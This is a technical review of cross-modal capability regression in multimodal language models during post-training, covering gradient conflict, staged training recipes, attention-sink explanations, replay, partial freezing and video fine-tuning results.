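# Capability trade-offs across input modalities during post-training

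## How one set of weights comes to serve text, images, video and long inputs

A multimodal language model accepts text and at least one other kind of input, such as still images, video or speech. Most such models process every input through a single language model, the backbone, using the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). After large-scale pretraining, developers post-train the model to follow instructions, handle longer inputs, answer as people prefer and refuse harmful requests. Because all inputs share the backbone, post-training on video can change how the model handles photographs or plain text, sometimes for the worse.

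A modality is a kind of input, such as text or video. An input regime is a modality together with the quantity and arrangement of the input. One photograph and six photographs belong to the same modality but to different regimes, and a model can be good with one photograph but poor with six.

### From a picture to a sequence of tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. To add sight, developers attach two more parts. An encoder, a network with earlier training on images, cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each patch. A connector, which some developers call a projector or merger, then converts those vectors into the form that the backbone uses for words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement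 in one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)) ; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the connector, emb the ordinary lookup of word vectors, and f the backbone. The semicolon joins the two lists of vectors end to end. After that, the backbone has no separate machinery for images. In their model the encoder has about 400 million weights, the connector 50 million and the backbone 743 billion, so nearly all the weights are in the shared backbone.

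Designs vary a little. The model in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of the backbone, but the same backbone weights still process text, images and video.

The same weights process several images, a video or a long document as a longer sequence of tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (Deshmukh, Chumachenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that resizes a picture and cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The model divides each tile into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 1,024 vectors, and then merges every four vectors into one, leaving 256 tokens. A large picture can fill 12 tiles plus a thumbnail, or 3,328 tokens. A video frame gets one tile. The model samples two frames a second up to a limit of 128 frames, so any video longer than about a minute becomes 32,768 tokens.

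Speech takes fewer tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a later NVIDIA model in which a second of audio takes about 12.5 tokens and twenty minutes about 15,000. A video of 512 frames takes roughly 141,000, or 75,000 if the model fuses frames in pairs. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 262,144 tokens of text, images and video in any mixture, and its training data include textbooks and two-hour films. It also places a text timestamp before each group of frames.

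To the backbone, a video differs from a photograph mainly in length and order, but skill with one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. Lee and colleagues trained only the connector, on single images, and left the backbone fixed. On the single-image tasks of BLINK, a test of visual perception, the model scored 50.9% with the images and 41.7% without them. On the multi-image tasks, the images made almost no difference, with scores of 39.6% with them and 37.8% without. This was partly because 44.5% of the model's answers to the multi-image questions contained no readable choice. A second backbone with a similar connector gained 8.8 points on the same tasks, so the failure is not universal, but it shows why a single score for "images" can mislead.

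### The usual order of training

A fixed backbone's answers to plain text cannot get worse, because its weights don't change. Most developers give up this advantage for better vision and train the backbone as well, in stages. The first part of the recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* is a fairly complete example. It consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

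| Stage | Longest input, in tokens | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Vision connector warm-up | 16,384 | Vision connector |
| Vision | 16,384 | Everything except the audio parts |
| Audio connector warm-up | 16,384 | Audio connector |
| Audio | 16,384 | Audio encoder and connector |
| All inputs together | 16,384 | Everything |
| Longer inputs | 49,152 | Everything |
| Very long inputs | 262,144 | Everything except the audio parts |

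The warm-up exists because an untrained connector feeds the backbone noise, and training the backbone on noise would damage it. Once the connector's output is usable, the developers unfreeze the other weights. The training objective can stay the same. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard two-stage recipe, in which both stages train the model to predict the text of the answer and only the set of trainable weights differs. Some recipes skip the warm-up. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) follows one that trains a randomly initialised connector and the backbone together from the start, because earlier work found that this took less compute and gave better results.

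In the stage shown in the table's last row, NVIDIA's developers train on very long documents with no audio data and freeze the audio encoder and its connector. Speech still passes through the backbone, which keeps changing, so freezing the parts specific to one modality does not shield that modality from the effects of training.

Preference training usually follows SFT. Each example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same request, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of these pairs. NVIDIA's developers combine DPO with a second loss that classifies single answers as good or bad, and they draw the answers from visual tasks. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model generates several answers to each prompt (16 in NVIDIA's case), a program or another model scores them,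 and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. NVIDIA applies reinforcement learning first to text, then to images, then to a mixture of images, video, audio and text, and finally to text again. The text rounds update only the language model and keep its lookup table for input tokens fixed, so that the representations of the different modalities stay aligned.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a training sequence meant to avoid degradation in any modality. The developers first train specialist models, then train a single model to imitate their outputs (distillation). Next, they use the model's behaviour on text requests as the target for its behaviour on spoken ones. They finish with reinforcement learning on interaction quality.

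Developers also label the stages differently. Qwen3-VL's developers use "pre-training" for the connector warm-up and the first rounds of full training, two of which run for about a trillion tokens each, and "post-training" for SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's developers call nearly the whole sequence "SFT". When comparing two models, it is safer to check which weights changed, and on what data, than to rely on stage names.

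### Better, unchanged or worse

A training stage on one regime can raise, lower or leave unchanged the model's score on another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced backward transfer, now the usual name for the effect of learning a new task on performance at an earlier one. This effect can be positive or negative, and researchers call a large negative effect catastrophic forgetting.

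All three outcomes occur in practice. The Qwen3-VL Technical Report describes better reasoning on both text and multimodal tasks after a stronger model was distilled into Qwen3-VL using text alone. In Nemotron Nano V2 VL, a training stage that used only computer code barely changed vision performance. Accuracy on questions about scanned documents went from 94.3% to 94.2%, and on a video test from 65.8% to 65.4%. The third outcome appeared in an earlier stage of the same model's training. Its score on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, fell from 77.9 to 8.8 after the first full round of training, which included about 40 billion tokens of text but no inputs longer than 16,384 tokens.

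This third outcome, cross-regime regression, is a fall in performance on one input regime caused by training on another. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) use the related term "cross-modal forgetting" in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* for damage that crosses from one modality to another. Cross-regime regression is broader because it includes losses within a modality, such as worse performance on short text after training on long text. A model that handles several images poorly may never have handled them well, so only a comparison with its own earlier version can show a loss.

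### When a step on video harms images

Why should training on one input damage another at all? Training works by small steps. For any set of examples one can compute the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the right answers, and the gradient of that loss, a vector with one entry per weight that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on video moves the weights a short distance, set by the step size η, against the video gradient:

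new weights = old weights − η · g_vid

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gains, Spatial Costs*, ask what this step does to the loss on images, which nobody is optimising at that moment. To a first approximation,

change in image loss ≈ −η ⟨g_img, g_vid⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A step that helps video also helps images if the inner product is positive, because the two gradients then point in broadly the same direction. If it is negative, the step makes images worse.

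Suppose a model has just two weights, with image gradient g_img = (1, 0), video gradient g_vid = (−0.2, 1) and learning rate η = 0.1. The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × (−0.2) + 0 × 1 = −0.2, so a training step on video raises image loss by about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The inner product of the video gradient with itself is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, so the same step lowers video loss by about 0.104. A developer watching the video score sees a clear gain, but will notice the rise in image loss, about a fifth as large, only if someone measures it.

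Two simplifications in the formula matter. It ignores curvature, the way the gradients themselves change as the weights move. Zhang and colleagues keep that term in their derivation, and show that a negative inner product guarantees a rise in image loss only when the step is small enough. If both losses in the example curved upwards equally in every direction, with curvature 1, each would end 0.0052 higher than the formula predicts: image loss would rise by 0.0252 and video loss would fall by 0.0988. Curvature can therefore do some harm even where the inner product is zero. The formula also describes a single step, while a training run has thousands, with new gradients at each. Small losses can accumulate if the conflict persists, or cancel if it does not. (Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of frames taken from each video affects the conflict.)

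There is some evidence that real gradients behave like this. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions they had got wrong and checked which of their earlier correct answers disappeared. Among questions whose inner product with the new training was negative, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. The difference was much smaller for one small LLaMA model on medical questions, which forgot 12.6% and 11.1%. These experiments used text only, so they support the general mechanism but don't test it on images or video.

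*Beyond Layers* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured conflict inside models that both interpret and generate images. It reports the cosine between two gradients, which is their inner product after each is scaled to length 1, and which runs from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1. In a model called Show-o, the gradient for understanding images had an average cosine of −0.18 with the gradient for generating the first quarter of an image's tokens, and −0.02 with the gradient for generating the last quarter. The two-weight example above has a cosine of about −0.20, so its mild conflict is realistic, at least for that pair of tasks.

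### Telling a loss from chance

A rise in loss need not change any answers, and what developers usually publish is accuracy on a finite set of questions. Part of any difference between two such scores is luck in which questions the test happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of this, the standard error. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, each either right or wrong, it is

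√(p(1 − p)/n)

Nemotron Nano V2 VL's original backbone scored 77.8% on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the finished vision model scored 77.1%. The standard error is √(0.778 × 0.222/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a fall of 0.7 points. The test is too small to rule out a real loss of that size, although comparing the two versions question by question would make it more sensitive. The standard error also doesn't cover the differences that would appear if the developers repeated the training. The 69-point fall on RULER is too large to need these caveats.

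To understand a trade-off in a particular model, we need to know which regime lost ground, how large the loss was compared with the test's error, what caused it, and whether the ability came back. The cause might be conflicting gradients, or training data that left out some length or arrangement of input. Nemotron Nano V2 VL recovered most of the ability it had lost, with a RULER score of 72.1 after a final stage of training on very long inputs.

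## Text and coding ability lost when a language model learns to see

NVIDIA's developers aimed to add vision to a text model, Nemotron Nano V2, while harming its text reasoning as little as possible. They tested the model on text after every training stage and published all the scores, which show where each ability fell and where it recovered.

The table shows three of the tests in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and RULER contains tasks on long texts. IFEval tests instruction following with demands that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Under the strict score shown here, an answer counts only if it meets every demand in the prompt.

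| Stage | Training data | Longest input, in tokens | LiveCodeBench | RULER | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 36 billion tokens, mostly images with text (connector only) | 16,384 | 70.0 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| 1 | 72 billion tokens with images or video, 40 billion of plain text | 16,384 | 50.9 | 8.8 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 55 billion tokens, including 17 billion of new video and multi-image data | 49,152 | 55.0 | 17.4 | 77.3 |
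| 3 | 15 billion tokens of code | 49,152 | 69.8 | 21.5 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 12 billion tokens of long text | 311,296 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 78.2 |

Stage 0 leaves the backbone fixed, so its scores are those of the original text model. Nearly all the losses came in stage 1, when the backbone's weights first changed. Besides the losses in the table, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.0% on the AIME 2025 competition mathematics problems and from 65.0% to 60.9% on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Accuracy on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, fell by less than a percentage point.

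The developers had tried to prevent this with replay, which means mixing earlier kinds of data into new training so that the model keeps its old abilities. More than a third of the tokens in stage 1 were plain text from the first round of the backbone's own fine-tuning, covering mathematics, science, code, dialogue, tool use, safety and other areas. The model lost 19 points in coding even though the replayed text included code.

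### Two repairs and one lasting loss

The developers first tried to fix the coding loss within stage 1 by adding more code to the mixture and by turning off loss scaling, presumably the weighting that stops very long or very short examples from dominating. Neither change helped. A separate stage trained only on a million code examples did help, and it barely changed vision scores. It took three and a half hours, compared with 30 hours for stage 1 on the same number of machines.

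It is unclear why a separate code stage worked when adding code to the mixture had failed. One possible reason is that the images in a mixture also change the weights, which may interfere with learning code. Another is that the separate stage used longer examples. The text examples in stage 1 averaged about 6,000 tokens (40 billion tokens over 6.5 million examples), and none could exceed 16,384. The code examples in stage 3 averaged about 15,000 tokens, under a limit of 49,152. On the test, the model reasons before it writes a program and may use up to 32,768 tokens. More code under the old limit might not have taught it to sustain reasoning of that length. However, AIME problems also require long reasoning, and the AIME score recovered to 72.7% in stage 2 without a mathematics stage. The developers did not distinguish between the two explanations.

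Sequence length is a more plausible cause of the collapse on RULER. The backbone's fine-tuning had included a later round on long texts, but stage 1 reused none of that data and limited sequences to 16,384 tokens. The model's RULER score rose slightly when the limit increased to 49,152 tokens, then sharply in stage 4, which used 74,000 examples from that later round, averaging 160,000 tokens each. NVIDIA's developers attribute the recovery to their long-context training but don't explain the fall. Stage 1's limit probably explains part of it, but only a text-only run under the same limit could show how much the images contributed.

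Instruction following fell almost seven points on IFEval in stage 1 and was still six points below the original model at the end. With 541 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two scores at this level is about 2.4 points, even when ignoring that both versions answered the same prompts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The later stages concentrated on video, code and long text, and none targeted instruction following.

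### What changed in the successor

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* describes NVIDIA's next model, for which the developers changed several things at once. The model has a larger backbone, with 30 billion weights, and also accepts audio. For the vision stage, the developers took plain text from the new backbone's own fine-tuning data, which they considered higher quality. They kept plain text in the later stages too, at about 6% of the tokens when training on all inputs began and 7% to 9% after that. The two text rounds of reinforcement learning reused data from the training of NVIDIA's text models.

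The finished multimodal model scored lower than the text model inside it on LiveCodeBench (63.2% against 68.3%) and AIME (82.1% against 89.1%). On MMLU-Pro and GPQA the gap was a point or less. The multimodal model scored higher on IFBench, another test of instruction following (74.2% against 71.5%), and on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents (41.0% against 35.9%).

That is nearly the reverse of the earlier model, which ended with its coding intact and its instruction following impaired. The two models took different tests, so their scores are not comparable. AIME also has only 30 problems, so a seven-point difference is about two problems. Still, the contrast suggests that which ability ends up weaker depends on what the late stages train. The comparison covers only the finished model, so it can't show whether coding fell further at an earlier stage and then partly recovered.

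### Exact instructions suffer more than knowledge

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports that formatting errors are common in vision-language models after supervised fine-tuning, so NVIDIA's developers gave partial credit for imperfectly formatted answers during reinforcement learning on images.

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) looked for the same weakness in released models from several developers. They extracted the backbone from each vision-language model and compared it on text alone with a text-only model of the same family. The table gives the differences in percentage points for three tests. MMLU tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. Sink Strength, in the second column, is a measure of a property of the text-only model.

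| Vision-language model | Sink Strength | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2.36 | +3.0 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.36 | +1.6 | −5.4 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.44 | −2.3 | −7.9 | −11.9 |
| InternVL3 | 1.18 | +3.0 | −8.9 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.18 | −2.1 | −9.6 | −14.3 |
| Molmo2-O | 0.24 | 0.0 | −18.7 | −42.7 |

All six models retained their knowledge but became worse at following instructions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 91 IFEval prompts that its text-only counterpart passed, and passed 39 that the counterpart failed. Many of its new failures involved punctuation, usually a comma where the prompt had forbidden commas. Other models cut a long essay short or gave only part of a phrase that the prompt had asked for word for word.

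The results for coding and long texts differed considerably from NVIDIA's. Across the five models other than Molmo2-O, scores on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, rose by 7.3 points on average, and RULER scores fell by 1.1. But the developers may have repaired losses during training, as NVIDIA's did, and comparing only the finished models would not reveal this. It is also uncertain whether the vision models were built from the text-only models they are compared with, so some of the differences may come from other changes in training.

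Choi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison to separate the effect of training on images from that of further training in general. They trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on images with instructions and another on text instructions, using the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate. After 10,000 steps, the IFEval score had fallen from 59.9% to 43.6% in the image run and to 55.8% in the text run, so training on images lowered the score about four times as much. The two datasets also differed in content and answer style, so the images themselves may not account for the whole gap.

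### The attention-sink explanation

Choi and colleagues trace the loss to attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. An attention head (a layer contains many) multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query and each available token's vector by another to get a key. Token p then receives the score

score_p = (W_q x_q) · (W_k x_p) / √d

where x_q and x_p are the two token vectors, W_q and W_k the matrices, and d the length of the query. The head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. In many models a large share goes to a token near the start of the text that carries little useful information. Researchers call this token an attention sink. It absorbs attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words.

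Sink Strength measures how firmly a text model holds its sink before any training on images. If a is the share of attention on the sink, it is the median, over the heads of the later layers and over token positions, of

log(a / (1 − a))

A value of 2.36 corresponds to a share of about 91%, a value of 1.18 to 76%, and Molmo2-O's 0.24 to 56%.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a small change ΔW to W_k. The score of token p then moves by (W_q x_q) · (ΔW x_p) / √d, which grows with the size of x_p. At the sink this vector can have a few enormous entries, so a change that barely affects other tokens can shift the sink's score a great deal. Let G be the sink's initial lead, on the same logarithmic scale as Sink Strength, and B the largest shift in its score relative to any other token. Choi and colleagues prove that the share of attention outside the sink after training is at most

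e^(B − G) / (1 + e^(B − G))

For Qwen3-VL, the median values are G = 2.36 and B = 2.06, which give a lower bound of 57% on the share of attention that goes to the sink. For Qwen2.5-VL, the medians are G = 1.18 and B = 5.01, and the lower bound is only 2%. Because these figures use medians, they are illustrations rather than strict bounds for each head. Choi and colleagues also measured attention on the first token directly and found an average of about 70% in Qwen3-VL and 3% in Qwen2.5-VL.

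Qwen3 backbones, unlike Qwen2.5 backbones, rescale the query and key of each head to a standard size before comparing them, so the size of x_p does not affect the comparison. Molmo2-O's backbone rescales all the heads of a layer together, which can leave individual heads with a weak sink from the start. Choi and colleagues suggest that a weak sink makes attention to individual words less steady, which lowers scores on tests with exact rules for the output, whereas factual knowledge is stored mainly in other parts of the network.

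Sink Strength ranks the six models by their IFEval loss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Over a wider set of 17 models the correlation is 0.88, though 13 of those models belong to the Qwen family. Measuring it takes about eight seconds on one GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a developer could use it to choose between backbones. It predicts the size of the loss much less accurately. Ovis2-8B starts from the same text model as Qwen2.5-VL and so has the same Sink Strength, but it lost 17.9 points while Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6.

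The evidence that a weakening sink causes the loss of ability is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. In the matched 3-billion-weight comparison, the image run's IFEval score fell from 59.9% to 36.8% over the first 1,000 steps, while its Sink Strength rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Over the next 9,000 steps, Sink Strength fell to 0.20 while the IFEval score partly recovered. If the weakening sink caused the loss, the sink should have weakened first. Choi and colleagues interpret Sink Strength as a sign of a model's final state rather than of when it loses an ability. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the early fall in the IFEval score.

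Choi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by flattening the largest entries in three sets of scaling weights that help maintain the sink in Qwen3-VL. When they flattened one set at a time, the three drops in IFEval score added up to 20 points. Flattening all three sets together lowered the score by 44 points. Exact instruction following in that model therefore seems to depend on this mechanism, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on images does its damage in the same way.

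The explanation also has not led to a fix so far. Choi and colleagues added the Qwen3-style rescaling to a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, then trained it on images. At the first checkpoint it scored 11% on IFEval, far worse than the version without the rescaling. They also tried seven ways of merging a finished vision-language model's weights with those of the original text model. None restored instruction following in Qwen2.5-VL, and most lowered its score by tens of additional points.

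### How much text to mix in, and for how long to train

The most common remedy is to mix plain text into the training data, and the amount matters. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, tested different amounts of text in a model with 1.4 billion weights. They stopped its text pretraining 80% of the way through, continued with 28 billion tokens containing a different share of captioned images in each run, and then fine-tuned each version on image instructions.

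Because the total number of tokens was fixed, each image token replaced a text token. A larger share of images generally improved vision scores and lowered text scores, although a small share slightly improved text scores too. With no text, performance fell sharply on both, so training on text preserves some ability that vision tasks also need. Keh and colleagues recommend that images make up 10% to 20% of the tokens at this scale, and found that a much smaller model did better with a larger share of images.

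These proportions come from late pretraining and may not suit post-training. In NVIDIA's stage 1, text made up 36% of the tokens, and coding ability still collapsed. The content of the text seems to matter as much as the amount. The data replayed in stage 1 left out long inputs, and the two successful repairs supplied the kind of text the model had become weak at handling.

Longer training can reduce a model's text ability or restore some of it. Keh and colleagues fine-tuned for one to four passes over the image instructions and found that vision improved up to the fourth pass, while text ability fell slightly. In the run by Choi and colleagues, the worst IFEval scores came within the first 3,000 steps, and the score was higher after 10,000 steps than after 1,000. Stopping that run early would have left the model worse at both vision and instruction following.

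### Training only some of the weights

A developer can also limit the damage by choosing which weights may change, with freezing the whole backbone as the extreme case. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested freezing only part of the backbone. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that could already process images and had a 7-billion-weight backbone. They taught it five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. The five datasets had about 108,000 examples in total, and the researchers reused no data from earlier tasks.

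Each layer of the backbone has two main parts. Attention uses four matrices, called projections, to gather information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. The network's gate and up projections detect patterns, and its down projection writes the outcome back into the stream of vectors from which the model predicts its next word. The table shows the average gain on each new skill and the change on eight other image tests after training on all five skills. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three training orders.

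| Weights trained | Gain on new skills | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Backbone | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward networks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up projections only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention projections only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |

When only the attention projections were trained, the model kept most of the new learning and nearly all of its old ability. When only the gate and up projections were trained, it learned almost as much as when the whole backbone was trained and lost about a tenth as much old ability. The number of trained weights can't fully explain the loss, because training the vision encoder, which has about 400 million weights, did far more harm than training the gate and up projections, which have 3.8 billion.

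The result also held for two other models, though not equally well. Training only the attention projections raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the other tests by 0.6 points but lowered LLaVA-NeXT's by 7.7. Training the full backbone lowered their scores by 24.6 and 35.9 points, respectively.

This is slightly at odds with the attention-sink account, which locates the harm in the query and key matrices, two of the four attention projections that Zhu and colleagues found safe to train. The studies may have measured different things. All eight of the other tests use images, and none checks whether a model follows exact instructions in plain text, as IFEval does. The models had also completed their large-scale training on images before the experiment began, so any effect of that training on a sink had already occurred. Comparing IFEval scores before and after attention-only training would do much to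 resolve the question. Until someone does this, the recipe is only indirect evidence about how to protect text ability.

### Using the original language model as a teacher

Zhu and colleagues also tried anchoring, which adds a penalty when the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier version. It reduced forgetting more than replaying examples from the earlier skills did. Anchoring usually requires extra computation because the earlier version has to run alongside the new one. In their tests, it cut training speed from 1.44 to 0.81 examples a second.

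The obvious anchor for text ability is the language model that the vision-language model was built from, but it cannot process images. *LINGUDISTILL* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) gives this original model some access to the image when it predicts the next word, without changing its weights. At every layer, the vision-language model computes keys and values for each token, including the image tokens. The values are the vectors that attention mixes together. The original model computes its own queries from the same input but applies them to the vision-language model's keys and values. Developers discard the original model after training, so the finished vision-language model is no larger or slower than before.

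The training loss for each example is

α · (distance from the teacher's predictions) + (1 − α) · (ordinary loss on the correct answer)

Irawan and colleagues set α to 0.7 for eight datasets that depend mainly on language and reasoning, and to 0 for nine that depend on reading documents, charts and text in pictures. They used the method to train nanoVLM, a small model with 460 million weights, for 4,000 steps. In the table, the text score averages results on two science tests, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The document score averages four tests, most of which involve reading documents or text in images.

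| Training | Text | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.444 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary, all 17 datasets | 0.382 | 0.592 |
| Ordinary, 8 language-heavy datasets | 0.384 | 0.587 |
| Teacher on all 17 datasets | 0.388 | 0.461 |
| Teacher on the 8 language-heavy datasets, no others used | 0.424 | 0.512 |
| All 17 datasets, teacher only on the 8 language-heavy ones | 0.444 | 0.557 |

Only the selective version (the last row) kept the text score where it had started. Restricting ordinary training to language-heavy data barely helped. This doesn't count as evidence against training on plain text, because every example in those eight datasets comes with an image. Besides its choice of datasets, the selective version differed from the uniform ones in using a larger α (0.7 against 0.5) and a different setting for how sharply the teacher's predictions count.

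In this experiment, the method prevented a further loss of ability, although Irawan and colleagues describe it as recovering lost ability. Every version started from the same vision-language model, which had a text score of 0.444, and the selective version finished with the same score. The comparison does not measure any ability nanoVLM had already lost when it first learned to see.

The text teacher made the model worse at reading text in images. On OCRBench, which tests this skill, the selective version scored 17.4% lower than the version trained in the ordinary way on all the data. Plain word recognition was nearly unchanged, and most of the drop came from tasks such as finding a particular field on a receipt or form. Irawan and colleagues examined 172 new errors and found that the model turned nonsense strings into real words (PEAEC became "peace"), read a valid answer from a neighbouring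 field, or paraphrased where it should have copied. Stronger expectations about what language usually looks like are a handicap when the task is to copy something unusual. The evidence comes from one very small model with one run per version, and larger models may not have the same trade-off.

### Erased, or no longer brought out

After narrow fine-tuning on images, a model seems to retain knowledge that it no longer uses in its answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of LLaVA-OneVision on counting, its average score on the eight other tests fell from 0.76 to 0.63. They then trained it on pathology questions, which have little in common with those tests, and the average rose back to 0.74. If training on counting had erased the knowledge, training on pathology questions is unlikely to have restored it.

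The researchers suspected that the model had instead acquired a general habit of giving numbers, since every answer in the counting task is a number. They asked it to caption 100 ordinary pictures at various points in training and recorded the probability it gave to number words. The higher that probability, the lower the model scored on the other tests, with a rank correlation of −0.84. When asked to describe a pair of knitted boots, one version trained on counting could still recognise them, but it replied that there were two boots and that they were grey and orange. After training on the pathology questions, which call for more varied answers, the habit faded and normal captions returned. The recovery also occurred when the skills were taught in a different order, though it was not quite complete.

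The stable MMLU scores found by Choi and colleagues are consistent with this view, since those models kept their factual knowledge while becoming worse at following rules about the form of an answer. But the 14 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost on GSM8K probably include mistakes in reasoning, because the study used a flexible rule to find the final answer. The failure of weight merging is also some evidence against a simple hidden-ability view. If fine-tuning had only added a bias and left the skill intact, one might expect moving the weights partway back to restore performance.

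NVIDIA's repairs are harder to interpret. Training on fifteen billion tokens of code restored the coding score, but this was direct practice in the missing skill, which could help a model relearn a lost ability or regain access to one it had kept. Stage 2 is the closest thing to a test with other material. It used mostly images and video, with some replayed text, and recovered only four of the 19 points lost on LiveCodeBench, so coding, at least, did not return by itself when the model trained on different data.

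## Video fine-tuning and the understanding of still images

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 20,000 videos and tested each model before and after on four image benchmarks and four video benchmarks. Video scores rose in nearly every case, but image scores often fell, even though a video is a series of still images. The researchers call this pattern the "temporal trap".

The study used models from three families: LLaVA-1.5, an older model built for single images; LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a successor adapted to video; and Qwen2.5-VL, which had already been trained on a mix of images and videos. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of each, plus Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The main runs took 8 evenly spaced frames from each training video, and further runs took 16, 32 or 64. Of the videos, 14,000 came with multiple-choice questions, 4,000 with open questions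 and 2,000 with caption requests. The training data contained no still images, so the study did not try replay, the most obvious remedy.

### Which abilities fell furthest

The clearest losses were on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions in 14 categories. Celebrity recognition scores fell by 80.59 points for LLaVA-1.5, 52.35 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 54.71 for Qwen2.5-VL (all with 7 billion weights). MME has two questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A category's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200. Random guessing gives about 75, and always answering yes gives 50.

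The table shows scores before and after video fine-tuning. The last row comes from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that also has questions about celebrities.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, celebrities | 135.9 → 55.3 | 136.5 → 84.1 | 165.0 → 110.3 |
| MME, reading text | 147.5 → 50.0 | 140.0 → 87.5 | 185.0 → 155.0 |
| MME, computer code | 75.0 → 50.0 | 57.5 → 42.5 | 162.5 → 170.0 |
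| MME, all 14 categories | 1,767.2 → 1,137.9 | 1,775.5 → 1,619.6 | 2,360.3 → 2,295.7 |
| MMBench, celebrities (%) | 68.9 → 27.5 | 64.1 → 69.2 | 97.0 → 96.7 |

The falls in celebrity recognition are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The category has 340 questions about 170 pictures. Whatever mix of right and wrong answers produced the scores, the standard error of the difference between two versions is at most about 10 points, and each fall is at least five times that.

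The models may not have stopped recognising the people. Qwen2.5-VL lost 65 points on MME, 55 of them in celebrity recognition, yet on MMBench it answered only one fewer of 396 celebrity questions correctly. LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved by five points on those questions. The two benchmarks use different pictures, but they also use different kinds of question. MME's are yes-or-no, while MMBench's are multiple-choice, like most of the questions that came with the training videos. Fine-tuning may have preserved the models' ability to choose between options while making them worse at answering yes or no.

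LLaVA-1.5 shows the strongest sign of such a habit. After fine-tuning, it scored exactly 50 in four categories of MME's yes-or-no questions, which is the score a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Similarly, the version of LLaVA-OneVision trained to count answered unrelated questions with numbers. But LLaVA-1.5 also fell to about chance on MMBench's celebrity questions, so its problems went beyond yes-or-no answers.

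Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning scores changed less than perception scores. Qwen2.5-VL gained between 7.5 and 7.9 points in each of MME's four reasoning categories, which cover common sense, arithmetic, translation and code. Three of these categories have only 40 questions each, and a single extra correct answer can add 7.5 points, so the gains are better read as little change than as improvement. Both LLaVA models' scores fell in most of the reasoning categories, though they had little room to fall in arithmetic and code, where they were already no better than guessing.

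### The averages for Qwen2.5-VL

Qwen2.5-VL's average scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. After training on 8 frames per video, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.07% to 61.67% on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, and from 88.03% to 87.82% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

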